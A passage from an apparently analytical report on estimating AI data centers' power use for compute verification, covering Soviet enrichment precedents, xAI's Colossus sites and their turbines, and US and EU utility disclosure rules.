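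The Soviet Union finished replacing diffusion around 1990. By then, its plants used about a tenth as much electricity for enrichment as before and had two to three times the capacity, so each unit of enrichment took 20 to 30 times less electricity.

The switch from diffusion to centrifuges began at Verkh Neyvinsk before Reeves had finished his estimate. A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges started up there in 1957, and the *Rosatom Newsletter*, published by Russia's state nuclear company, dates the decision to switch to 1958. A full-scale centrifuge plant followed, in 1962–64 according to Bukharin and 1964–66 according to Podvig. Podvig estimates that it raised the site's capacity by about 40%, or 0.72 million SWU a year.

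That expansion would have been very hard to detect from the power supply. If 1.8 million SWU took about 900 MW, another 0.72 million by diffusion would have taken about 360 MW. Centrifuges using 20 to 30 times less electricity per SWU would have taken 12 to 18 MW. The early centrifuges were probably less efficient than the later ones on which that ratio is based, but even at five times the consumption, the new plant would have stayed within Reeves's error margin of 150 MW.

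Soviet engineers also put centrifuges in former diffusion buildings, where an aerial photograph would not show them, and the last diffusion plant at the site kept running until the 1970s. In a 1964 estimate, American intelligence analysts considered significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion complex was so large. Soviet officials encouraged this mistake by not protesting when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet program, patented a centrifuge design in the West. They kept quiet because a protest would have shown that they were using the method themselves.

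Centrifuges also made it feasible to build a small plant in secret. At the old rate of 600,000 kWh per kilogram, enriching enough uranium for one 20 kg warhead a year would take an average of 1.4 MW, although a diffusion plant that small would be impractical. With centrifuges, the same enrichment would take about 45 to 70 kW, less than one Nvidia rack with 72 recent chips uses. Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned the commission in a report that a small clandestine centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build, even for a relatively underdeveloped country. The National Security Archive has published the report. Iran's centrifuge program remained largely secret until 2002.

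### How far the precedent applies to AI

Reeves's method is more useful than his numbers for studying AI data centers. A large site needs power lines, substations and generators, and a state that classifies its electricity statistics still has to build them in view of cameras. State ownership did not keep the Urals network secret. Its managers let a magazine photograph the room from which they controlled the region's grid, and engineers and official historians published line lengths and generator counts. The CIA got its answer by combining these details, which took an experienced power engineer and most of a year. A full history of the atomic sites' power supply from 1947 to 1957 took another year.

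Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear program, warned in 1945 that steam from cooling towers would give away the first plutonium complex. He urged the government to build it beside a lake, whose water could cool the reactors without towers. AI developers have the same problem, because satellite images show a data center's cooling equipment.

A single site gives a weaker signal today. Verkh Neyvinsk alone took about 15% of the Urals' generating capacity, whereas a 1,000 MW data center would use less than 0.1% of Chinese power generation. Analysts would have to find the local lines and substations, as Reeves did.

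The larger difference is that a diffusion plant could only enrich uranium, while a data center's chips can do work other than training. A diffusion plant could make reactor fuel as well as weapons material, but an analyst who knew its power use and efficiency could put an upper limit on how much weapons material it made. A data center's power supply also limits how much training it could do, but the actual amount might be zero.

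Efficiency gains make electricity use weaker evidence of both uranium enrichment and AI training, but they come much faster in AI. The Soviet enrichment complex took about three decades to cut its electricity use per unit of enrichment by a factor of 20 to 30. If chips and training methods keep improving at the rates that EPRI and Scher and Thiergart cite, the electricity needed to train a model of fixed ability will fall by a factor of about four each year, matching the whole Soviet reduction in about two and a half years. The evidence weakens first for models that were at the frontier a few years earlier, because a hidden site could train them with a much smaller substation.

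## The xAI data centers in Memphis

In July 2024, the electric utility in Memphis, Tennessee, marked substations and their capacities on a Google Earth image of a former Electrolux factory. The factory was becoming Colossus 1, the data center where xAI (now SpaceXAI) would train Grok 3. The company has since built Colossus 2 near the Mississippi border. Utility documents, court filings and aerial photographs cover both sites unusually well, so the grid's records can be compared with what was there.

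### What the utility published

The city owns Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which buys its power from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). MLGW's image showed an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the building and a planned 150 MW one to the northwest. Under the earlier full-load assumptions, 8 MW can run about 4,000 H100s.

The 150 MW supply needed approval from TVA's board. Local environmental groups opposed it in a letter, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (Memphis coalition, 2024), that raised concerns about grid reliability. In a letter to TVA that August, MLGW (2024) denied that it was subsidizing xAI and said the company would build the new substation and hand over part of it to the utility. The board approved the supply in November. "We have an obligation to serve," TVA's chief executive said after the meeting, according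 to LPM (2024), a public broadcaster in Kentucky.

According to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), Colossus 1 was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a further substation was under construction to deliver it. MLGW expected to supply the full 300 MW by December 2025 if TVA approved. xAI also had to use less grid power when regional demand was high, so a dip in the metered load would not necessarily mean the chips had stopped.

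Satellite images gave a similar figure for the additional substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that it was about the same size as the one MLGW had labeled 150 MW, and so probably had about the same capacity. This was right, but it was an easy test because there was a labeled substation next door for comparison, and MLGW had announced the second 150 MW months before the satellite took the image in October 2025. Without a labeled neighbor, a substation's size would be a much rougher guide to its capacity.

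All of this became public even though the city owns the utility, MLGW. Public ownership may even have led to more disclosure, since a city utility has to answer to residents, and MLGW published much of its information in response to their objections.

### Gas turbines behind the meter

MLGW's figures cover only the power that came through its substations, and xAI ran gas turbines on site before the new substation was ready. By August 2024, three months before TVA's vote, 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 MW were powering Colossus 1, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The civil rights organization filed it in a lawsuit over xAI's later power plant in Mississippi. Fortune (2025) also reported in January 2025 that xAI was running temporary generators while MLGW worked on the connection. The NAACP alleges that by the end of March 2025 the site had 35 turbines with a capacity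 of 421 MW, almost three times what the grid supplied.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines and later represented the NAACP, obtained aerial photographs dated March 31, 2025, that show 35 turbines. Sources disagree about how many of them had permits. FAS reports that the authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while the NAACP says that xAI neither applied for nor received any permit before it started running the first 16. Depending on which account is right, either 20 or all 35 of the turbines lacked permits in spring 2025. The NAACP's account is more specific, but it comes from a party to a lawsuit against the company.

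xAI began removing turbines after the public complaints, and in July 2025 it received a permit for 15 permanent ones. The satellite image from October showed 12. FAS takes this as a sign that xAI was complying. The number does fit the permit, but a count alone does not establish that these were the models the permit covered or that they stayed within its emission limits.

Counting turbines also does not give the site's power draw. Their 421 MW and the 150 MW from the grid add up to 571 MW, but in September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the whole site at about 300 MW, a little over half that total. Some of the turbines were probably spares, or were there to supply power until more arrived from the grid. An analyst who counted only grid power would have estimated the site at half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

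### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment avoids this problem, because the chips' heat has to leave the building whether the electricity came from a utility or a turbine. Colossus 1 has air-cooled chillers, which are boxes with many small fans that blow air over coils of refrigerant. It also has cooling towers, which release heat from water and have a few much larger fans, often several meters across. Both are visible from above, but counting a chiller's fans requires an image with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better.

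Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. An analyst identifies the equipment in an image, estimates the capacity of one unit and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system has to remove along with the heat from the computing equipment. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

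Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two 5.5-meter fans. Its model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under the industry's usual conversion of about 4.4 kW of heat removed for every three gallons a minute.

Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, because the same cooling unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had used those same figures to adjust the model, so it may be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI expects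 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also fails at standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. Cooling equipment indicates only the maximum power a site could use, since an image does not show how fast the fans are turning.

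Epoch AI's estimates of Colossus 1's power range from about 200 to 500 MW, according to FAS. The published figure of 300 MW is only the sum of xAI's two requests for grid power. Power can also be estimated from the number of chips. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), the SemiAnalysis report with the 300 MW figure, puts Colossus 1 at about 200,000 H100s and similar chips, plus 30,000 newer ones. The 200,000 alone would need 350 to 410 MW at the servers' full rating, or about 290 to 330 MW if the servers peak 18% below it, like the one at Brookhaven.

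| Evidence on Colossus 1 | Power |
|---|---|
| Grid supply, 2025 | 150 MW |
| Grid supply if TVA approved the second request | 300 MW |
| Gas turbines on site, March 2025 | 421 MW of generating capacity |
| Cooling equipment | 200–500 MW |
| 200,000 H100s, without the newer chips | 290–410 MW |

The cooling estimate has the widest range in the table, but it can be made without help from the utility or xAI. A government could use it to tell that Colossus 1 was one of the largest clusters of its time, but the range is too wide to enforce a limit of, say, 250 MW.

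### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the state line

xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet for Colossus 2 in March 2025. By August 22, Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 air-cooled chillers there, or about 200 MW of cooling, but their image showed neither a substation nor turbines. MLGW's records would not have explained how the site got its power. The utility's 2025 update says that xAI had not submitted a final request for electricity there, so MLGW was not studying a connection.

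The power for Colossus 2 came from Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, had bought a former Duke Energy power plant there in July 2025 and was installing gas turbines. A data center needs a large substation when its electricity arrives at the high voltage of a transmission grid, but over a mile, medium-voltage lines can carry the power straight to the site. The NAACP lists at least ten transformers between the rows of turbines in Southaven. The equipment an analyst would expect to find beside the data center was therefore in another state. The turbines were there too, so a search for their permits in Memphis would have missed them. In May 2025, the Greater Memphis Chamber had correctly stated that there would be no turbines for Colossus 2 in Memphis.

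An analyst could also have wrongly credited xAI with a grid connection by assuming that the nearest substation served Colossus 2. According to MLGW, a very large substation stands just west of the data center, and TVA has its own gas-fired power plant just across the state line. xAI had not formally requested that connection.

Better evidence came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out the turbines and, as a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reports on its business to investors. Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, or about 1,140 MW across both Memphis sites. Solaris expected to have more than 1,100 MW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

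xAI's consultants also told Mississippi's environmental regulator what they were installing. The NAACP attached their emails to its complaint, along with aerial and satellite images. Later numbers come from court filings reported in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) and from an agreement with the regulator, described by Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*.

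| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | – |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 400 MW |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | 495 MW |
| June 2026 | 57 | about 1,050 MW, if the average size stayed the same |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,270 MW, on the same assumption |

The number of turbines in the first group is certain, but their total capacity is not. The consultants put the capacity of these 18 turbines at 400 MW, while the figures that the NAACP gives for each model add up to at most 366 MW. Not all of the turbines were running. A thermal camera showed at least nine in operation on October 31.

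### The claim of one gigawatt

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the cluster had only about 350 MW of cooling. The 119 chillers that Ontiveros and colleagues had counted provided about 1.7 MW of cooling each. If Colossus 2 used similar chillers, 350 MW of cooling would take roughly 210 of them, and a gigawatt would take almost 600.

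The uncertainty of the method is too small to explain the difference. Suppose the cooling system's true capacity was twice the estimate, the largest error that the product specifications allow, and that it removed only heat from the computing equipment. IT power would then be 700 MW, and multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 980 MW for the whole site, slightly below a gigawatt. With the usual error factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the whole site would use about 690 MW.

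The power supply also falls short of a gigawatt. The Southaven plant had 27 turbines that month, totaling 495 MW. Nine of them had arrived only in December, and the consultants had told the regulator that these would not run until they had pollution controls, some of which were still incomplete on January 8. To reach a gigawatt, the grid would have had to supply at least another 500 MW. But *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI* (Hardiman, 2025) had reported in August that MLGW's chief executive expected to provide little power, if any, and that TVA might not provide much either. The chief executive was presumably talking about Colossus 2, since MLGW was already supplying 150 MW to Colossus 1.

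These two checks are largely independent, because one uses the heat leaving the building and the other uses the electricity going in. Both suggest that Colossus 2 was well below a gigawatt in January, though larger than nearly any other cluster at the time.

The turbine counts suggest that the Southaven plant had grown to a gigawatt of generating capacity by about June 2026, though some of that may have been in reserve. xAI also owns a third data center, Colossus 3, less than a mile from the plant. By April, the company had not announced how it would power Colossus 3. In late 2026, Epoch AI's database still listed Colossus 2 as having less IT power than the 1,037 MW at New Carlisle.

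### The dispute over the Southaven turbines

xAI did not apply for an air-quality permit for its first turbines in Southaven. Such applications normally provide some of the information about electricity use that a utility's meter misses. On July 25, 2025, xAI wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it could install the turbines without permits. The department agreed four days later, on the grounds that each turbine would stay on a trailer, which made it "mobile", and would be at the site for less than 12 months.

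The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It argues that federal rules treat a turbine on a trailer as stationary if it does not move while running, and that Mississippi's federally approved plan has no exception for equipment that stays less than a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It is asking the court to stop xAI from running them without permits, and to impose pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Neighbors have brought a separate class action over the noise.

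xAI replies that it relied on the department's decision. In a brief summarized in MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case over Mississippi gas* (2026), it also argues that the NAACP is interfering with decisions that Congress left to regulators. Mississippi's governor and the US Justice Department have both taken the company's side. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported in October that the department had asked for a court declaration that it could end the suit.

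Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that on October 19 the court refused a Justice Department bid to end the NAACP's case, and on October 30 it denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that that view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The case now goes ahead, with any penalties still to be decided.

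In July, the company agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines, which it expected to take a year (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). MZX Tech has a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines at the same site, which the state's permit board upheld after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The permit covers 1,200 MW, more than twice the capacity of the 27 turbines in the complaint, and limits emissions of nitrogen oxides to 423 tons a year. It also makes the plant's planned size public, which the exemption for the first turbines had not done.

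## What utilities in the United States and Europe disclose

Few data centers are as well documented as the xAI sites in Memphis. American utilities normally publish total electricity use for whole regions or customer classes and keep each customer's use confidential. Anyone looking for a particular data center has to combine those totals with permits and construction filings.

A site with a facility power of 100 MW makes a convenient test case, since it could finish the 10^26 run described earlier in about two months. At 70% of capacity, its annual consumption would be

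100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 = 613 GWh

or about as much as 58,000 American homes use. The table lists the public American records in which such a site might appear.

| Record | Smallest unit published | Can an outsider pick out one 100 MW customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand | A grid region or a zone within it | Not in Texas or Virginia; perhaps in a very small territory |
| Annual sales | A utility's sales to each class of customer | Only at a small utility |
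| Connection requests | Varies; totals in Texas | Rarely, and the project may never exist |
| Regulators' dockets | One project | Often, though the name or the load may be blacked out |
| Air permits | One site | Usually, from its generators |
| Texas market data | One site that sells reductions in demand | Yes, after 60 days |

### Hourly and annual totals

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Energy Department, publishes hourly demand for each balancing authority, an organization that keeps supply and demand equal within its territory. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the balancing authority for most of Texas. A customer drawing a steady 100 MW is too small to see in ERCOT's total. That load is just over 0.1% of ERCOT's record demand, while Texas demand can rise by more than 25 GW between early morning and late afternoon on a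 hot day, and a 1% forecast error at average load is about 500 MW.

A single customer is still hard to see in the figures for smaller zones. Dominion Energy's zone, which includes the data centers of Northern Virginia, has a peak above 20 GW, so the same customer is less than 0.5% of it. Even Colossus 1, which took about 5% of the Memphis utility's peak, is hard to see because EIA's hourly figures don't separate Memphis from the rest of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The cluster's first 150 MW of grid power is 0.4% of the authority's record demand of about 35 GW.

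Data centers stand out in regional load when many of them change their demand at once. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, an event that NERC later investigated. However, about 60 sites were involved, and an outsider could not have identified them from the regional total.

EIA's annual figures come from Form 861, on which each utility reports its sales, revenue and number of customers in each state. The form separates residential, commercial and industrial customers, and data centers usually count as commercial, along with shops, offices and hospitals. A 100 MW data center would add less than 1% to Dominion's sales in Virginia, but it could double the sales of a rural cooperative with 50,000 households, an increase that would be obvious from two years of data.

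The annual figures are quite informative for whole states. A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) cites EIA data showing that growth in commercial demand between 2019 and 2023 was concentrated in a few states, including Virginia. Commercial demand in Virginia rose by about 14,000 GWh, equivalent to the annual use of 23 of the 100 MW sites. This is good evidence of a growing industry, but the increase could have come from 23 large sites or 200 small ones.

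Two less familiar records can reveal a single customer's electricity use. Large investor-owned utilities file Form 1 with FERC each year, listing electricity sales and the average number of customers under each rate schedule. If a data center has a schedule to itself, the form shows its consumption for the year. In Texas, some large customers earn money by offering to cut their demand when ERCOT needs it. After 60 days, ERCOT publishes data on each of these participants, including its power draw. Bitcoin mines have taken part because they can stop at little cost, but a company in a hurry to finish a training run has less reason to.

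### Requests for power in Texas

ERCOT reports total large-load requests by review stage and project type but does not name the developers. The total was about 63 GW at the end of 2024 and has since grown to the 474 GW mentioned earlier.

Duplicate requests can inflate the total several times over. A developer who wants one 300 MW data center may apply at four locations, adding 1,200 MW to the queue, and keep whichever connection comes first. Other applicants have no customer yet and hope to sell a site with a power supply. Even completed data centers tend to use less power than their developers requested. When ERCOT prepared its 2025 long-term forecast, it found that data centers already connected were drawing, on average, 49.8% of the power requested for them, and it scaled down future requests accordingly.

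Texas tried to address duplicate requests for grid connections with Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025. It applies to new customers of 75 MW or more, although the state's Public Utility Commission may lower the threshold. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, describe its backup generators, and tell the utility whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. The information about duplicates goes to the utility and the authorities, not to the public, so ERCOT may learn which requests overlap while outsiders still see only a total.

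The fee alone is unlikely to discourage many applicants, since a large AI data center costs billions of dollars. Requiring them to pay for the capacity they reserve seems to work better. The utility AEP Ohio had more than 30 GW of data center requests before Ohio's regulators approved a tariff in 2025 that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether or not they use it. About 13 GW remained afterward. Some of the projects that left may have been real and moved to a cheaper state, so the drop of more than half is an upper limit on how much was speculation.

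Other states are adopting similar tariffs. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that public opposition to data centers, shifting state policies and the way utilities make their profits complicate the effort. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has some reason to accept optimistic requests, and this affects how far an outsider should trust its forecast.

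The Energy Department has also urged PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, to track continuously whether each requested project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill on demand forecasting, which EPSA, the power suppliers' association, welcomed in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand* (2026). A list of projects that had actually entered service would be far more useful than the queue of requests to someone looking for undeclared clusters, but PJM would have to publish it.

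### Virginia's filings and nondisclosure agreements

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and Dominion Energy serves most of them. Dominion gives its investors aggregate figures on these customers. Data centers bought about 26% of the electricity it sold in Virginia in 2024. At the end of that year, it had contracts at various stages for about 40 GW of data centers, nearly twice as much as in July. Less than a quarter of this capacity was under signed agreements for electric service, and most of the rest was under letters that authorize Dominion only to start designing a substation. This breakdown is more useful than a single total because an analyst can discount the early-stage contracts.

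Individual sites appear in filings with Virginia's State Corporation Commission, which has to approve transmission lines of 138 kilovolts or more. To justify a new line, Dominion explains what it will supply, maps the route and the substation, and usually gives the expected load. It often refers to the data center company only as "the Customer", so the lines are public but the analyst has to find out which company they supply. Reeves had nearly the opposite problem in the Urals, where he knew which sites he was interested in and had to find their power lines.

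Dockets in other states have similar gaps. When Entergy asked Louisiana's regulators for permission to build three gas plants totaling about 2,260 MW, mainly for one data center, the customer in the application was Laidley LLC. This was a subsidiary of Meta, which announced the project a few weeks later. Even before then, the size of the plants showed that someone was planning one of the largest data centers in the country.

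Air permits are the most dependable record of a single site. A data center normally has enough diesel generators to keep running through a power cut, and in Virginia these need a permit from the Department of Environmental Quality, which posts the permits online. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, so an analyst can estimate the site's maximum load without the utility's help. A 100 MW site, for example, needs 34 to 40 generators of 2.5 to 3 MW each, plus spares. The estimate doesn't show how much electricity the site actually uses, because the generators rarely run. It will also be too low for a training cluster that has backup power only for its cooling and storage, which is a reasonable way to save money when an interrupted run can restart from a saved copy.

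Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington looked at 31 Virginia localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers and found that 25 had signed nondisclosure agreements. A typical agreement bars officials from revealing the company's name or the details of its plans, sometimes including how much power and water it needs. Virginia's public records law also exempts some business information that companies share while negotiating over a new site.

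These agreements mostly delay disclosure, because a company still needs zoning approval, a building permit and an air permit, and each creates a public record of the size of the building or its equipment. The occupant's name can stay hidden much longer. The land may belong to a shell company, the building to a developer and the servers to a tenant who appears in none of the filings. For an agency that wants to know who is training models, not knowing the occupant is a bigger problem than not knowing how much power the site uses.

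In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a separate rate class, starting in 2027, for Dominion customers with demand of 25 MW or more and steady loads. Most of them will be data centers. If Dominion reports sales to this class on FERC's Form 1, the total will closely approximate the electricity used by large data centers in its territory, but it will not reveal any one customer's use because the class will have dozens of customers.

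### EIA's attempts to survey data centers

The United States has no metered national total for data centers' electricity use. The Energy Department estimated that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, a figure Edwards (2026) cites in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The estimate comes from a model based on shipments of servers and other equipment. Private firms sell data with direct or indirect information on individual sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

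EIA has the legal power to make companies answer its surveys, but under the Paperwork Reduction Act it must first publish its plans, invite comments and get approval from the White House budget office. In 2024 it tried a faster route to survey bitcoin mines, but gave up after a lawsuit. In August 2025 it published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) inviting comments on its existing electricity surveys. It did not survey data centers separately until 2026, and that began as a voluntary survey.

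On March 25, 2026, EIA (2026) launched three pilots, using online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, Senators Warren and Josh Hawley asked for a stronger measure, mandatory annual reports. Seven technology companies had just signed a pledge at the White House to supply or pay for the power they need. One of the senators' reasons was that nobody could check whether the companies were keeping this pledge without data on how much power they used.

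In April, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that EIA planned a mandatory survey. In his reply, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, described the pilots as a necessary step toward the survey and promised a second round in at least three more states. The questions cover annual electricity consumption, the type of data center, and on-site generation, which would include gas turbines like those in Memphis.

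EIA has not said how many of the 196 companies answered, and Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots by late November. The response may have been low. In another voluntary survey, fewer than a third of data center companies replied when a Texas agency asked how much water they used, as Martinez reports in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026). A company with something to hide would presumably not reply.

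On November 27, EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, each taking an average of 8.7 hours. The first survey, in 2027, would cover the previous year. Voltgrid News points out that EIA does not state in its notice whether companies would have to respond. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

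The threshold is low enough to cover any cluster that could do the 10^26 run, even one that took nine months. But the survey would do little to expose such a cluster. Under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, EIA plans to publish only aggregate results. The law also prevents the government from using a company's answers for regulation or law enforcement without the company's consent, so an American agency enforcing a limit on AI training could not simply ask EIA for them. And since the survey is annual, a 100-day run could end a year before anyone reported its electricity use.

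Utilities may disclose more under a new law. The president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, mainly an overhaul of permits for energy projects, on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). Edwards reports that utilities will have to list the electricity they sell to data centers separately. The change applies to Form 861, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), which summarizes a legal analysis from JD Supra.

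Unlike the proposed survey, Form 861 provides data that EIA publishes for each utility. If EIA treats the new data center category like the existing ones, the sales figure for a utility that serves only one data center will be that site's annual consumption from the grid. Dominion's figure will still combine its many data centers. Neither figure will include on-site generation.

Grid operators are also getting better lists of their large customers. In July, PJM proposed a registry that would let it cut power to large users during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC has since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, 商傳媒 reports, and NERC has proposed reliability standards for data centers of that size connected at 100 kilovolts or above. The 100 MW test case would fall under both measures. But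 they are meant to keep the grid stable, and a registry that only the operators can read doesn't give foreign governments or journalists any new information.

### Reporting in the European Union and Ireland

The European Union made reporting mandatory well before the United States. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, just above what the 10^24 run needs on H100s. Operators first had to file by September 15, 2024, and now file every May for the previous calendar year. A 2024 European Commission regulation requires them to report installed IT power, total energy use, the energy used by the computing equipment, water consumption, reused waste heat and several other quantities. The Commission can calculate each site's PUE from the two energy figures.

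Almost none of this information is public for individual sites. Under the directive, operators must publish their information, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information. The 2024 regulation set up a European database that publishes totals and averages for each country and for the Union. It also requires the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual data centers confidential. The top size category starts at 10 MW, so the 100 MW site would be grouped with sites a tenth its size.

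The rules also exempt data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection, so a military training cluster would be absent from both the confidential and the public records. Compliance has been poor even among ordinary operators. A technical report for the Commission found that only roughly a third of the sites that should have filed in the first round did so. A site's absence from the database therefore doesn't show that its operator is hiding something, because most operators of unlisted sites are probably just late or unaware of the rules.

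Ireland does better with a simpler method that does not depend on companies filling in a form. Its Central Statistics Office identifies the meters that belong to data centers, gets their readings from the network operator and publishes the quarterly total. The series begins in 2015, when data centers used about 5% of the country's metered electricity.

| Year | Data center consumption | Share of metered electricity |
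|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,240 GWh | 5% |
| 2023 | about 6,330 GWh | 21% |
| 2024 | about 6,970 GWh | 22% |

The 2024 total is equivalent to a steady draw of about 790 MW, small enough that a single large cluster would visibly increase it. Consumption grew by about 640 GWh from 2023 to 2024, almost exactly what the 100 MW site uses in a year. If such a site had opened in secret and the statisticians had included its meter, the industry's growth would have doubled.

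They could include it only if they knew it was a data center. A cluster in a building registered as a warehouse or a factory would raise the industrial total instead, unless someone at the network operator noticed its flat load. The quarterly figures also don't separate one new 100 MW site from ten older sites that each added 10 MW. Metered totals are more informative in a small country like Ireland. In the United States, where data centers use more than 20 times as much electricity, the same method would give an excellent national statistic but would not reveal a 100 MW cluster.

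### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

Companies give two main reasons for keeping their electricity consumption confidential. The first is that a rival who knew a site's power use could estimate how many chips it has and how quickly it is expanding, and a detailed load profile might reveal when a large training run started and stopped. The second applies when companies are looking for land, since prices rise once sellers know that a large technology company is interested.

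The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strong for hourly readings but weak for an annual total published many months later. Sites differ so much in computing capacity per megawatt that a yearly figure gives a rival only a rough idea of a site's capacity. Companies also announce the size of their clusters when it suits them, as Musk did with Colossus 2.

The city of The Dalles, Oregon, where Google has data centers, sued to avoid giving *The Oregonian* records of the company's water use, arguing that they were a trade secret. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. Google went on expanding there and now publishes water use by site. Water use is less revealing than electricity use, but the case suggests that officials accept claims of commercial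 harm without much evidence.

The companies' second reason is security, and there is real precedent for the concern. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and in 2022 an attack on two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers. FERC already restricts access to detailed engineering information about critical parts of the grid. An attacker could use a diagram showing which transformer a data center cannot run without, but the site's consumption for the previous year would probably add little, since the building, its cooling equipment and its substation are all visible from above.

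*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that secrecy leaves grid operators without data, so they make cautious and expensive plans that customers end up paying for. It also notes that published estimates of the electricity used by one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers have so little primary data. ARI wants Congress to order EIA to set up standardized, mandatory reporting.

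A utility or regulator can plan the grid using confidential data, without making each company's figures public. Texas, PJM and the European Union have all adopted some form of this compromise. It does little for outsiders who suspect undeclared training, since they would have to trust the regulator that holds the data.

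## Bitcoin mines in China and the United States

The Chinese and American governments have both tried to find bitcoin mines among their electricity customers. A mine houses computers that compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of payments to bitcoin's shared ledger and earns new bitcoin. A mine's load resembles a data center's because racks of machines run at nearly constant power day and night. But a mine can be very small, can move in shipping containers, and can switch off within seconds without losing any work.

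The two searches differed in more than the type of grid. China banned mining in 2021, so its miners had a reason to hide, while American mines are legal and many belong to companies that advertise their size to investors.

### The search in China

In April 2021, China had 46% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to a University of Cambridge estimate reported by The Edge Singapore. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of Chinese mining was in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. Miners moved with the seasons to get cheap power. Sichuan and Yunnan, which have large hydroelectric dams, accounted for 63% of the country's mining in the wet summer months and 30% in winter.

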